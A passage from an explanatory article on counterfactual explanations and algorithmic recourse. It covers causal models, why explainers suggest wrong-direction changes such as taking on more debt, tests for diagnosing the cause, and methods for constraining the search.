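When features cause one another, a person who changes one of them usually changes others too, so the result can differ from what the counterfactual described. For example, a raise may lead someone to save more or to take on more debt. Debt can therefore rise as a side effect of following good advice, even if the model penalises debt and the explainer finds the closest counterfactual.

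### Why a list of feature changes is not a list of actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that people make when they use counterfactuals as guidance:

- Each change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data alone can put different features on a common scale.
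- An explanation can ignore decisions in other areas of the person's life.
- The model is stable over time, is monotone and has only two outcomes.

The first assumption fails for the applicant described earlier, who raises their income by moving to a better-paid job but loses their years of employment. Barocas and colleagues point out that waiting for a raise instead adds to the length of employment, so a smaller raise than the counterfactual specified may be enough. A short explanation also leaves out the features that should stay the same, so the applicant may not know that length of employment matters.

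Monotonicity matters because people rarely hit a target exactly, and those who fall a little short or overshoot would still expect to be better off than before. Barocas and colleagues describe two models under which they might not be. One favours applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. The other, like the model worked through earlier, rewards debt only at higher incomes.

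A monotone model removes this danger when features change one at a time. It does not guarantee that an action helps, because an action that improves one feature may worsen another.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each feature, which gives the feature's value in terms of its direct causes and unrecorded background factors. For example, a person's savings might equal 30 per cent of their salary plus an amount that reflects their habits and past luck. The causal graph shows these relationships with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

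An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value by replacing that feature's equation and leaving the others in place. Raising someone's salary therefore raises their savings, but paying a gift into their account does not raise their salary.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this savings equation to show why the closest counterfactual can ask too much of people. Their applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the savings and requires $225,000. Predicting the effect of a raise takes three steps:

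1. Work out the background factors from the applicant's present record. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 comes from background factors.
2. Replace the salary with its new value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on salary, keeping the background factors the same.

Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total, because the dollar counts once and also brings 30 cents of savings, which count five times. The applicant is $25,000 short, so they need a raise of $10,000.

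| | Salary | Savings | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Counterfactual that changes only salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Counterfactual that changes only savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise, with its effect on savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The raise is 13.3 per cent, which the paper gives as 14. All three altered applicants are exactly at the threshold, so the example works only if the lender approves applicants at that point.

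The closest counterfactual overall adds $5,000 to savings. Karimi and colleagues calculate that this would take the applicant about twice as much effort as the raise, although the raise leads to a more distant point. Their measure of effort counts only what the person changes directly, so it excludes the extra $3,000 of savings that results from the raise. The equation also leaves out time, since someone who saves 30 per cent of a $10,000 raise needs a year to save $3,000.

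Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the listed features generally reproduces the counterfactual only if those features do not affect other features. Otherwise, the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

They tried their method on the German credit data, using an assumed causal graph and fitted linear equations. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the closest counterfactual added six years to his age. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than the closest counterfactual. That figure depends on the assumed graph, and one of the graph's four features was gender, which the widely used version of the dataset does not record reliably.

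### When a good action raises debt

The side effect of a raise helps the applicant in the savings example, but it can hurt when the raise leads to more debt. Suppose again that the score is income minus half of debt and that an applicant needs one more point. Each extra unit of income now also causes half a unit of extra debt, perhaps because people with higher salaries take out larger mortgages. Each unit of income then adds 1 point directly and takes away 0.25 through debt, for a net gain of 0.75, so the applicant needs 1/0.75, or about 1.33, more units of income.

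| What happens | Change in income | Change in debt | Points gained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closest counterfactual, as described | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Approved |
| The applicant earns that much more, and debt follows | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.75 | Refused |
| The applicant earns enough to cover the extra debt | +1.33 | +0.67 | 1.00 | Approved |
| The applicant earns more and also declines to borrow | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Approved |

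In the third row, higher debt results from the action and is not itself a recommendation. Someone who borrowed 0.67 without earning more would lose a third of a point. But a table of before-and-after values would show only that income and debt both rose. The earlier correlation-aware distance gave the same changes, 1.33 and 0.67, without any causal assumptions.

In the reversal test, putting debt back to its old value raises the score, so the extra debt did not help win the approval. This correctly describes the model, but it does not mean that the applicant could have avoided the debt without a second action, such as turning down the larger mortgage. To tell whether a change is a consequence or advice, a reader needs to know which features the person is supposed to act on.

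Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a similar example in which spending follows income. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, and the applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending stayed the same, a raise of 0.5 would be enough. If each unit of income causes α units of spending, the required raise is

1 / (2(1 − α))

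With α at 0.5, the raise needed is 1, twice as much as before. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough, because spending grows at least as fast as income.

The same can happen with debt. If each extra unit of income led to three more units of debt, it would lower the score by half a point, even though the model is monotone in both features and income moved in the expected direction.

### Direct and indirect effects without a causal graph

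*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) presents DEAR, a method intended to account for such side effects without a causal graph. DEAR learns from the data how features vary together. It splits each record into a feature to act on, such as income, and a short code that summarises the rest. Training makes the code independent of income. A decoder then rebuilds the full record from income and the code.

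To find recourse, DEAR changes income, keeps the code fixed and lets the decoder fill in the other features. The change in income is the direct effect, and the resulting changes elsewhere are the indirect effects. The cost splits in the same way. If the decoder adds half a unit of debt per unit of income, then raising income by d has a squared cost of

d² + (0.5d)²

where the first term is direct and the second indirect. For the raise of 1.33, this gives 1.78 plus 0.44. The extra debt counts as a cost here, whereas Karimi and colleagues would count only the effort of earning more. The split would also let a lender label the extra debt as a side effect.

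However, the decoder learns associations. If a third factor such as age raises both income and debt, the decoder may add debt when income rises, even though a raise would not cause any borrowing. Pawelczyk and colleagues motivate their work by contrasting a promotion with a move to a new company, which change time in the job in opposite directions. The decoder also cannot represent both routes, because it returns a single value for time in the job given a new income and a fixed code.

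### Tracing a change back to earlier conditions

An intervention describes what would follow from an action, while a backtracking counterfactual describes which earlier conditions would have made the present different. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) define an intervention as overriding an equation while keeping the background factors fixed. Backtracking keeps all the equations and changes the background factors, preferably as little as possible.

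Suppose an applicant's debt equals half of their income plus a background factor that reflects their taste for borrowing. What would the applicant's score have been if their debt had been one unit higher?

- *Under an intervention*, the applicant borrows one more unit and earns the same. The score falls by 0.5.
- *Under backtracking*, the applicant might have had a stronger taste for borrowing, which gives the same result. Or they might have earned two units more, which would have brought one more unit of debt and raised the score by 1.5. A mixture of the two is also possible.

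The answer under backtracking depends on how easily each background factor may vary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues represent this with a probability distribution around the actual values. If the distribution is normal with the same variance for both factors, then in the most likely case income is 0.4 higher and the taste for borrowing is 0.8 higher, so the score falls by 0.1. If the variance for income is more than four-thirds of the variance for taste, the score rises.

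The sentence "with more debt, you would have scored higher" can therefore be true of a model that penalises debt, if higher debt would have been a sign of higher income. It would still be wrong as advice to borrow.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that recourse calls for interventions, since a person who acts needs to know what will follow. They recommend backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, because it depends only on how the background factors jointly determine the features. For the same reason, it cannot reveal causal direction. In their example, X causes Y in one model, Y causes X in another, and a background factor drives both in a third, but all three models have the same backtracking counterfactuals.

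*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to images. When the method generates a counterfactual version of a handwritten digit with brighter strokes, it also makes the strokes thicker, because brightness and thickness are positively related in that dataset. The method assumes that the causal graph is known and that no unrecorded factor influences more than one feature.

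### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

The causal recourse method of Karimi and colleagues accounts for how features affect one another, but not for how they affect the outcome the model predicts. An action can therefore get a person accepted without improving the actual outcome. In a Covid example from König and colleagues, an infected visitor is allowed into a hospital after taking cough drops, despite still being infected.

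König and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulated data with known causes. In one dataset, an employer predicts programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from signs of skill on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as recording more edits. In all three datasets where such shortcuts worked, both methods had improvement rates close to zero.

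König and colleagues' method looks for the action that takes the least effort while giving the person a good *outcome* with a chosen probability. It therefore recommends changing only causes of the outcome, which in the programming example meant getting a degree or gaining experience. These improvement-focused recommendations took more effort than the others, but acceptance rates for people who followed them hardly changed when the researchers retrained the model on the same data. The retrained models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the other recommendations.

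A promise of improvement can also imply a promise of acceptance. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability γ of improvement, and it accepts scores above t, then the probability of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, this is 90 per cent.

For debt, the distinction matters most if the model gives higher scores to applicants with more debt, for instance because earlier lenders gave larger loans to people they already trusted. Causal recourse might then recommend the wrong-direction change, more borrowing, as an action in its own right. This would be bad advice, because the lender would approve the application but the applicant would be no more likely to repay. An improvement-focused method with correct causal knowledge would recommend borrowing only if borrowing itself made repayment more likely.

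The same counterfactual could still help someone challenge the decision. König and colleagues treat contesting a decision and obtaining recourse as separate goals. An explanation used to contest a decision should reflect how the model actually produced it, however odd that may be. They suggest showing such explanations alongside the recommended actions.

### What if nobody knows the causal graph?

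The main objection to causal recourse is that causal models are rarely available. Karimi and colleagues concede this, but reply that the objection applies to any method that recommends actions. Using a method without a causal graph implicitly assumes that features do not affect one another, or that people can keep the other features fixed without effort. This reply convincingly rebuts the claim that ordinary counterfactuals avoid causal assumptions, but it does not establish that a guessed graph gives better advice, because a wrong graph can also mislead people.

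Other researchers try to use less causal knowledge. König and colleagues offer a version of their method that needs only the causal graph, not the equations, provided no unrecorded factor influences several variables at once. This version predicts an action's average effect among similar people, which *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes as less accurate than an estimate for the individual.

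Plečko and colleagues consider full causal models too demanding for most practical uses. They also point out that predictions for an individual usually keep background factors fixed, although those factors can change between one attempt and the next. A student who fails an exam, attends extra teaching and tries again may have slept better or worse the second time. Plečko and colleagues therefore develop ways to learn from records of the same people before and after they act.

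Even unlimited data may leave the direction of a causal link open. Suppose that income and debt, each in units of its standard deviation, have a correlation of 0.8. Two simple causal models fit such data equally well:

| Causal model | Raise income by 1.67 | Borrow 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of income causes 0.8 of debt | Debt rises by 1.33; gain of 1 point | Income stays the same; loss of 1.67 points |
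| Each unit of debt causes 0.8 of income | Debt stays the same; gain of 1.67 points | Income rises by 2.67; gain of 1 point |

The second model could describe people who borrow to pay for training. If it is correct, an applicant can win approval by borrowing, even though the lender's score penalises debt, whereas under the first model borrowing only lowers the score. Raising income by 1.67 wins approval under either model, so an applicant can rely on it without knowing which is correct.

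In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026), Li, Sinnott and colleagues search for actions of this kind. In their example, it is impossible to tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each causal graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that sets both savings and debt works under both. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), by contrast, assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future research.

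Sometimes no single action works under every graph. Li and colleagues therefore also tested requiring an action to work under only a given share of the graphs. One test used 1,000 simulated people the model had refused, with 20 features in a chain and 20 possible graphs.

| | Must work under all 20 graphs | Must work under at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| People who received a recommendation | 341 | 436 |
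| Recommendations that worked under the true model | 251 | 184 |

With the weaker requirement, more people got a recommendation but fewer of them benefited, because it allowed an action to fail under four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted causal models, so passing that check was poor evidence of real success.

The result was different in a simulated loan study with eight possible graphs. When applicants could increase their savings directly, 922 out of 1,000 received a recommendation that passed under every graph, but only 19 did when they could not. Requiring a recommendation to pass under half of the graphs raised the number receiving one from 19 to 202, and more people actually succeeded.

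These results assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no unrecorded factor influences several features. Li and colleagues advise anyone who gives such a recommendation to state what share of the candidate graphs it works under and which ones it fails under.

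## How can one find the cause in a particular case?

One can find the cause of a wrong-direction change by checking the column names, then the model, then the search, and finally the training data. This order saves work because an error at one stage can make all the later results misleading. The early tests only require running the model on altered inputs, but the later ones also require the explainer and the training records, which a rejected applicant won't have.

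### Check names, codes and units

One first converts the counterfactual back to the original units, because explainers often work with rescaled features. One then finds out what each changed column records, what its codes stand for and which units it uses, and compares the average outcome for each code. If people with a supposed history of default were far more likely to get approval, as in the Credit Approval data, the column's name is probably wrong.

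Impossible values may stand for missing data. *DECE* (2020), which presents a visual tool for exploring counterfactuals, describes a hypothetical medical student who studies a network that predicts diabetes. Some of the counterfactuals that change a healthy prediction to diabetes have a blood pressure of 0, probably because of missing entries. The student switches to a model trained on clean data, but low blood pressure still raises the predicted risk, so the missing entries were not the whole explanation. She then reads that nerve damage from diabetes can lower blood pressure and accepts this as the reason. This explanation is weak because the network predicts who will have diabetes within five years, and such damage normally comes after the disease.

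In another scenario from the same work, which uses the German credit data, a developer finds that changing a borrower from male to female can turn a good credit rating into a bad one, and suspects gender bias. In the usual version of that dataset, some women share a code with single men, so one cannot tell from this column how the model treats women.

### Undo the changes, singly and in groups

Next, apply the reversal test: put debt back to its query value, and record both the decision and the score.

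- *The model still approves and the score does not fall.* The extra debt did not help here, so the search is the main suspect.
- *The model still approves but the score falls.* The model rewarded the extra debt, although the applicant didn't need the points.
- *The model refuses.* The extra debt was needed alongside the other changes, and the model is not monotone in debt.

A rise in debt can look unnecessary when either it or another change would be enough for approval. One can check by undoing the other changes that seem unnecessary, separately and in combination, and testing each time whether approval is lost without the extra debt. If it is lost in any of these versions, extra debt leads the model to approve at least some applicants it would otherwise reject.

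This test should use exact values, not the rounded ones in a printed table, because many counterfactuals lie just past the decision boundary and rounding can move them back across it. Columns calculated from one another should change together. If the records include both debt and the ratio of debt to income, restoring only debt to its original value makes the record inconsistent.

### Plot the model's response

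The reversal test compares only two values of debt. To see the values in between, one can plot the score as debt varies across its range, first with all other features held at their query values and then with them held at their counterfactual values. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) calls a plot of such lines, one for each case, an individual conditional expectation plot.

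In the example with the score i + d(i − 1), each unit of debt lowers the score by 1 at the query's income and raises it by 1 at the counterfactual's income. If two curves slope in opposite directions at the same level of debt, debt interacts with at least one of the other features that changed. A difference in steepness is weaker evidence of an interaction, because converting scores to probabilities flattens curves near 0 and 1.

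A model's response to a single feature can also change direction without any interaction between features. *The What-If Tool* (2019), which presents software for probing models, describes a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. One person with a capital gain of $3,411 received a low prediction, while the most similar real person with a high prediction had a gain of $0. This looked odd, especially since raising the first person's gain to $20,000 also produced a high prediction. The response curve showed that the network associated small gains with low income and large gains with high income. A gain of zero, which 90 per cent of people had, was not clearly associated with either.

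Average curves can hide effects that depend on another feature. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that falls by 5 for each unit increase in one feature when a second feature is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. The partial dependence curve for the first feature, which averages all the individual curves, was nearly flat.

Varying one feature while holding correlated features fixed soon produces cases that do not exist. If nearly all high earners in the data have mortgages, the low-debt end of a high earner's debt curve describes almost nobody. Goldstein and colleagues therefore mark each case's actual value on its curve. They trained a network to predict the quality of white wines. As pH increased, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines first fell and then rose. No such wines had a pH in the range where predicted quality rose, so the rise was an extrapolation.

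*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises checking for dependence between features first and interpreting dependent features together. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) points out that the curve may have no clear meaning when features partly constitute one another, as debt and the share of a credit limit in use do.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to keep the comparisons close to real cases:

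1. Divide the range of debt into short intervals.
2. For each real person in an interval, subtract the model's score at the bottom of the interval from its score at the top, leaving that person's other features unchanged.
3. Average these differences within each interval, and add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.

Apart from a constant that centres the curve, the result is

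ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ)]

where zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k, nₖ is the number of people in it, and xᵢ stands for person i's other features. The outer sum runs up to the interval that contains x.

Apley generated 50 datasets with two closely correlated features and trained a neural network on each. The accumulated local effects curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

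Accumulated local effects are still averages. If the score is the product of two positively correlated features, the accumulated curve for either feature is U-shaped and the partial dependence curve is flat. Apley considers it unclear whether either curve means much without the interaction. For a particular applicant, the two individual curves matter more, and the accumulated curve shows whether the model responds the same way on average.

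### Look for real cases near the counterfactual

If the extra debt itself raises the model's score, one can count the training cases close to the counterfactual and check their outcomes. If many similar people owed that much and repaid, the training data would support the approval. If there are none, the counterfactual may lie in an isolated region where the model approves applicants without such support.

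Whether a counterfactual is close to the training data depends on the distance measure. With dozens of features, even typical cases can be far apart, so an analyst should compare the counterfactual's distance from its nearest training case with the usual distance between a training case and its nearest neighbour. Artificial records, which make up most of the obesity data, should not count as support.

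A pair of real cases can be almost as informative as a reversal test. *The What-If Tool* describes students who trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk. For many encounters, the closest record with the opposite prediction differed only in the officer, date and time. The students had not planned to study the officer's identity, but concluded that it was the most important feature.

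### Repeat the search

One can run the explainer again from several random starting points. If a rise in debt appears in only some of the runs, it is probably left over from the starting point. If it appears in every run, one can switch to a distance that adds up the change in each feature separately, and turn off any terms that reward plausibility or variety. If the rise then disappears, the distance or one of those terms probably caused it.

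This result should not override the reversal test, since a change may disappear only because there is more than one way to get approval, as in the interaction example.

It also helps to check whether other applicants get the same odd change. In *AdViCE*, Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2021) present a tool that displays many people's counterfactuals together. Using it on a model trained on HELOC, the home-equity credit data, they found that almost every counterfactual changed the average age of a person's credit accounts. They saw this as a problem because applicants cannot quickly change it. A pattern like this rules out a one-off accident but not a flaw in the explainer, which can also recur for every applicant.

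### Retrain the model

One can draw a new sample of the same size from the training records, allowing repeats, and train a new model on it in the same way. After doing this several dozen times, one can give each model the original counterfactual and the version with debt put back. Generating new counterfactuals instead would mix differences between models with differences between searches.

If the extra debt raises the applicant's score in nearly all the retrained models, the effect is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. If it raises the score in some models and lowers it in others, there are probably too few informative records. Retraining cannot reveal a fault that all the samples share, such as a wrong label or the absence of rejected applicants.

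Goldstein and colleagues propose a related test of whether an apparent interaction is more than noise. They fit a model in which the feature has no interactions, use it to generate 19 artificial sets of outcomes, and train the original type of model on each. A viewer then tries to pick the real plot of individual curves from the 20. If there were no interaction, the viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking correctly. In data on 156 patients from a trial of depression treatments, the real plot was easy to identify. For the effect of pH on wine quality, the evidence of an interaction was modest.

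### Compare the model with the data, then ask about causes

If the response persists after retraining, one can compare it with the records by checking how repayment varies with debt, first overall and then among people who are similar in their other features.

- *The model contradicts both comparisons.* Suspect the training or the code that prepares the data.
- *The model agrees only when the other features are held fixed.* Correlated features or a suppressor can explain the direction.
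- *The model agrees with both comparisons.* Either the expected direction is wrong, or the records give a misleading picture of what debt does.

The two comparisons can differ without either being wrong. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that measures of importance often differ drastically depending on whether they account for correlations between features. The choice of features to hold fixed also matters, because holding a collider fixed can create an association.

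We still need to know whether borrowing more would make this person more likely to repay, and we cannot learn this from the model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that anyone can find what causes a system's decision by changing its inputs, but this does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the computer. An experiment would help. The pneumonia project showed that someone who knows how the records came about can help too.

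### From results to a verdict

The table gives the expected test results for the examples worked through so far.

| Example | When the odd change is undone | Further evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Foreign worker" with swapped labels | Either result is possible | The corrected codes have the opposite meaning | Wrong label |
| Debt left over from a random start | Still approved; score rises | A longer search removes the extra debt | Unfinished search |
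| Income +1.33 and debt +0.67 under the Mahalanobis distance | Still approved; score rises | Extra debt appears from every start, but not with a feature-by-feature distance | Choice of distance |
| Income +1.33 and debt +0.67 after a raise | Still approved; score rises | The explainer calculates debt from income | Assumed causal link |
| Score i + d(i − 1) | Refused | Debt curve falls at the query and rises at the counterfactual | Interaction |
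| Pocket of approvals at high debt | Refused | No similar approved cases in the training data | Unsupported response, which the search selected |
| Four groups of borrowers | Score falls | Debt goes with less repayment overall, but more when the share of the limit used is fixed | Correlated features |
| Breakfast before a blood test | Predicted risk returns to 66% | Carbohydrate is related to diabetes only when glucose is fixed | Suppressor |
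| Lender with records of approved borrowers only | Score falls | Records agree with the model but leave out rejected applicants | Selected records |
| Debt and share used with a correlation of 0.98 | Score rises or falls, depending on the model | Direction changes with retraining | Too little data |

Causes can combine, as they do for the pocket of approvals. It can also happen that only part of a change is necessary. If debt rises by three units and the first is enough for approval, the other two may be left over from the search. Moving debt back in small steps, instead of all at once, would show how much of the increase was needed.

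Some cases give identical results in every test of the model. The two examples with income up by 1.33 and debt up by 0.67 have the same numbers and the same reversal results, so one can tell them apart only by the design of the explainer. Selected records, unrecorded treatment and a real benefit from debt can also give the same results as one another in every test. In the published credit example, one cannot complete even the first step, because the bank hid what its columns mean.

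### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues want whoever provides a counterfactual to do some of this checking. Their proposed Explanation Card accompanies the counterfactual and states which everyday readings of it are correct. It covers three:

- *Monotonicity:* going further than the counterfactual suggests will also work.
- *Stability of the counterfactual:* the advice will still work if other features change somewhat in the meantime, for example if the applicant gets two years older.
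- *Stability around the input:* the same change would work for similar applicants.

For a decision tree, the provider can check these readings directly. A tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, so each final group is a box with limits on some features. Everyone in a box gets the same decision. The box that contains the counterfactual therefore shows how far each feature can move with the approval still in place. To find similar applicants for whom the same change works, the provider shifts this box back by the recommended change and takes its overlap with the query's box.

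On one example card, the advice to a loan applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. This advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. Another card is for a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. According to this card, the model would predict a high income if the person had a master's degree and worked 32 hours, provided that their education "does not exceed a master's degree". A neighbouring box may lead to the same prediction, so this condition does not prove that a doctorate would hurt.

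The boxes can also help with the reversal test. If the counterfactual's box includes the applicant's original debt, restoring that debt cannot reverse the approval. Otherwise, the provider still has to run the model to check.

The random forest mentioned earlier lacks monotonicity and both kinds of stability. Günther and colleagues also prove that, without either kind of stability, people can infer nothing in general from a counterfactual about how a sufficiently flexible model treats other cases, because such a model can give the stated decisions at the query and the counterfactual and behave in any way elsewhere. Either kind of stability is enough to fix this, but monotonicity alone is not. A stable region can still be too small to help anyone, so a card has to state the region's size. The example cards for counterfactuals use single trees, and stable regions are harder to find for forests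 and neural networks. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings.

### Faults found by probing models

Changing inputs and watching the output has exposed faults that accuracy figures did not reveal. *The What-If Tool* describes a researcher who found that a model in use did not respond to a feature the researcher expected to matter, because a bug had kept that feature from reaching the model. In another case, an engineer compared two models that predicted a health measurement and noticed that one nearly always predicted higher values. The code that prepared that model's data had swapped each patient's first and last measurements. The error figures had looked reasonable because the same code prepared the test data.

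Those discoveries came from response curves and comparisons between models, but counterfactuals have played a more direct part in correcting image classifiers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual that was supposed to turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one. It made a watermark more visible and did not change the expression, which suggests that the classifier had learned to rely on the watermark.

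*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual images to repair the classifier. A judge decides whether each counterfactual changed the feature that defines the class. If it did not, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier. The judge can be a human expert, but in most of the experiments it was a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation.

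One of the datasets contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles from rats. The number of cell layers defines a follicle's stage of growth, but size alone would classify 82 per cent of the images correctly. The counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before the correction and its cells afterwards, and average accuracy across the four combinations of size and stage rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent. When a judge answered at random on simple artificial images, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit came from the judge's knowledge and not just from the extra images.

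Bender and colleagues tested their method only on images, though they expect it to work on other kinds of data. Its results also depend heavily on the explainer. On artificial images where background brightness misled the classifier, their preferred explainer raised average accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent, while two others brought no improvement. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to searches that do not converge, produce too little variety, or favour features that take up little of the image.

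## Should wrong-direction changes be prevented, and what is lost if they are?

Whether to prevent wrong-direction changes depends on what the counterfactual is for. A recommendation to borrow more is useless to a person who wants advice, but leaving such changes out may remove evidence that someone else needs to understand how the model treats debt. Developers can prevent these changes by restricting the search, which leaves the model as it is, or by restricting the model during training.

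The simplest restriction on the search is a ban on raising debt. Its effect depends on why debt rose. If the rise was left over from a random starting point, the ban does no harm, because the model approves the applicant without the rise. If more debt raises the score, the ban can lead to a more distant counterfactual. With the score i + d(i − 1) from the earlier example, the closest counterfactual raises income by 2 and debt by 1, but under the ban income has to rise by 3. If the explainer can reach approval only by raising debt, the ban leaves it with no counterfactual to return.

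### Causal and one-way constraints

An early proposal came from Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They objected that a counterfactual can look typical of the data and still be impossible to reach, such as one that gives a person a master's degree without making them any older. Their remedy changes the distance. For a feature with no known causes, the distance still starts from the query. For a feature with known causes, it starts from the value that those causes predict. If income causes debt, the term for debt is

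Dist(debt′, f(income′))

where debt′ and income′ are the counterfactual values and f gives the average debt at that income.

Developers rarely know f, so Mahajan and colleagues also offer simpler penalties. For a feature that can only rise, such as age, the penalty is −min(0, x′ − x), which is zero if the feature rises and grows as it falls. To discourage increases in debt, a developer would use max(0, x′ − x). For a pair of features, the method fits a straight line and pushes its slope towards the expected sign. When people cannot express their knowledge as rules, they can label sample counterfactuals as feasible or not, and the explainer learns from the labels. In tests on census data and simulated data, these methods produced more feasible counterfactuals than methods without causal assumptions or feedback.

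Feasible changes can still go in the wrong direction, and the causal distance can even introduce such changes. Suppose debt is typically half of income. If a counterfactual raises income from 4 to 6, the causal term is smallest when debt is 3, however heavily the model penalises debt. The term also ignores the applicant's current debt, so for someone with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, it is smallest at a debt of 2 even if income stays the same. The causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues avoids this by keeping each person's background factors fixed.

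### Directional coherence

A more direct approach compares each change in the counterfactual with the effect of changing that feature alone. *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence* (Domnich and Vicente, 2024) gives the example of a bank that advises a couple to raise the applicant's income and lower the co-applicant's. People expect a higher income to help, whichever applicant earns it, so the advice is shocking even if the model would approve the result.

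Let x be the query and x′ the counterfactual, and let zᵢ be a value of feature i that makes the desired decision more likely when nothing else changes. With n features, the score is

coherence = (1/n) Σᵢ sgn[(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(zᵢ − xᵢ)]

Here sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A feature adds to the score if it moves the same way in the counterfactual as it would alone, and subtracts from it if it moves the opposite way. The explainer, CoDiCE, adds a penalty of 1 − coherence to terms for validity, distance and the number of changed features. As written, the formula gives its top score to a counterfactual that changes every feature, so it works against sparsity.

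On a diabetes dataset, CoDiCE's coherence averaged 0.82 with only this penalty, and 0.56 with only the distance term or only the sparsity term. On the German credit data, the full method had a coherence of 0.93 or 0.94, depending on the distance measure, and always found a valid counterfactual. Three other explainers scored between 0.73 and 0.79 and found valid counterfactuals for 34 to 63 per cent of the queries.

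The model in these comparisons was a logistic regression, in which raising a given feature moves the prediction in the same direction for everyone. If the directions used to judge coherence came from the model, every incoherent change was unnecessary and would not have counted as needed in a reversal test. Removing such changes would then lose no information about the model.

A model with an interaction might give an applicant the score i + d(i − 1), where i is income and d is debt. At the applicant's present income, debt lowers the score, so lowering debt counts as the right direction. But the closest counterfactual raises both income and debt, because debt raises the score at the higher income. CoDiCE would count this as incoherent and favour a counterfactual that raises only income, so the reader would not learn about the interaction. Domnich and Vicente suggest that repeated incoherence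 could point to parts of the model that need investigation, but that works only if someone records it.

By default, the directions come from the model, so if more debt always improves the model's prediction, a counterfactual that raises debt counts as coherent. Domain knowledge enters only if the user supplies directions, which then override the model's.

### Relations and rules from experts

Some explainers let experts describe how features belong together. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, present DANCE, which represents these relations as a graph with arrows between features. In its linear form, it predicts each feature from the features that point to it and penalises the difference:

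L_plaus = (1/|V|) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − Σₚ wₚᵢ x′ₚ)²

Here |V| is the number of features, and wₚᵢ measures how much feature i changes with feature p. A second form uses probability tables, which can rule out combinations such as a pregnant man. DANCE can learn the relations from data, or experts can set some or all of them. If the two conflict, the expert's relation replaces the learned one.

Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 datasets, using learned relations between features in every case. DANCE scored best on plausibility, but the measure was the same penalty that DANCE minimises. Switching the penalty on improved plausibility by about 20 per cent. It also made the counterfactuals less varied, changed more features, and reduced the model's probability for the desired class by 10 per cent. More features changed because altering one feature forces changes in those that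 depend on it. If debt rises with income in a learned relation, for example, DANCE may add debt when it raises income.

In a case study, marketing experts drew up the relations for a model that predicts whether an email campaign will do badly. Of 5,000 campaigns predicted to do badly, DANCE found a successful change for 3,248, or 65 per cent. Most of the counterfactuals changed a single feature, and the sending hour changed most often. A change counted as successful if it altered the model's prediction, and the model was right only 67 per cent of the time.

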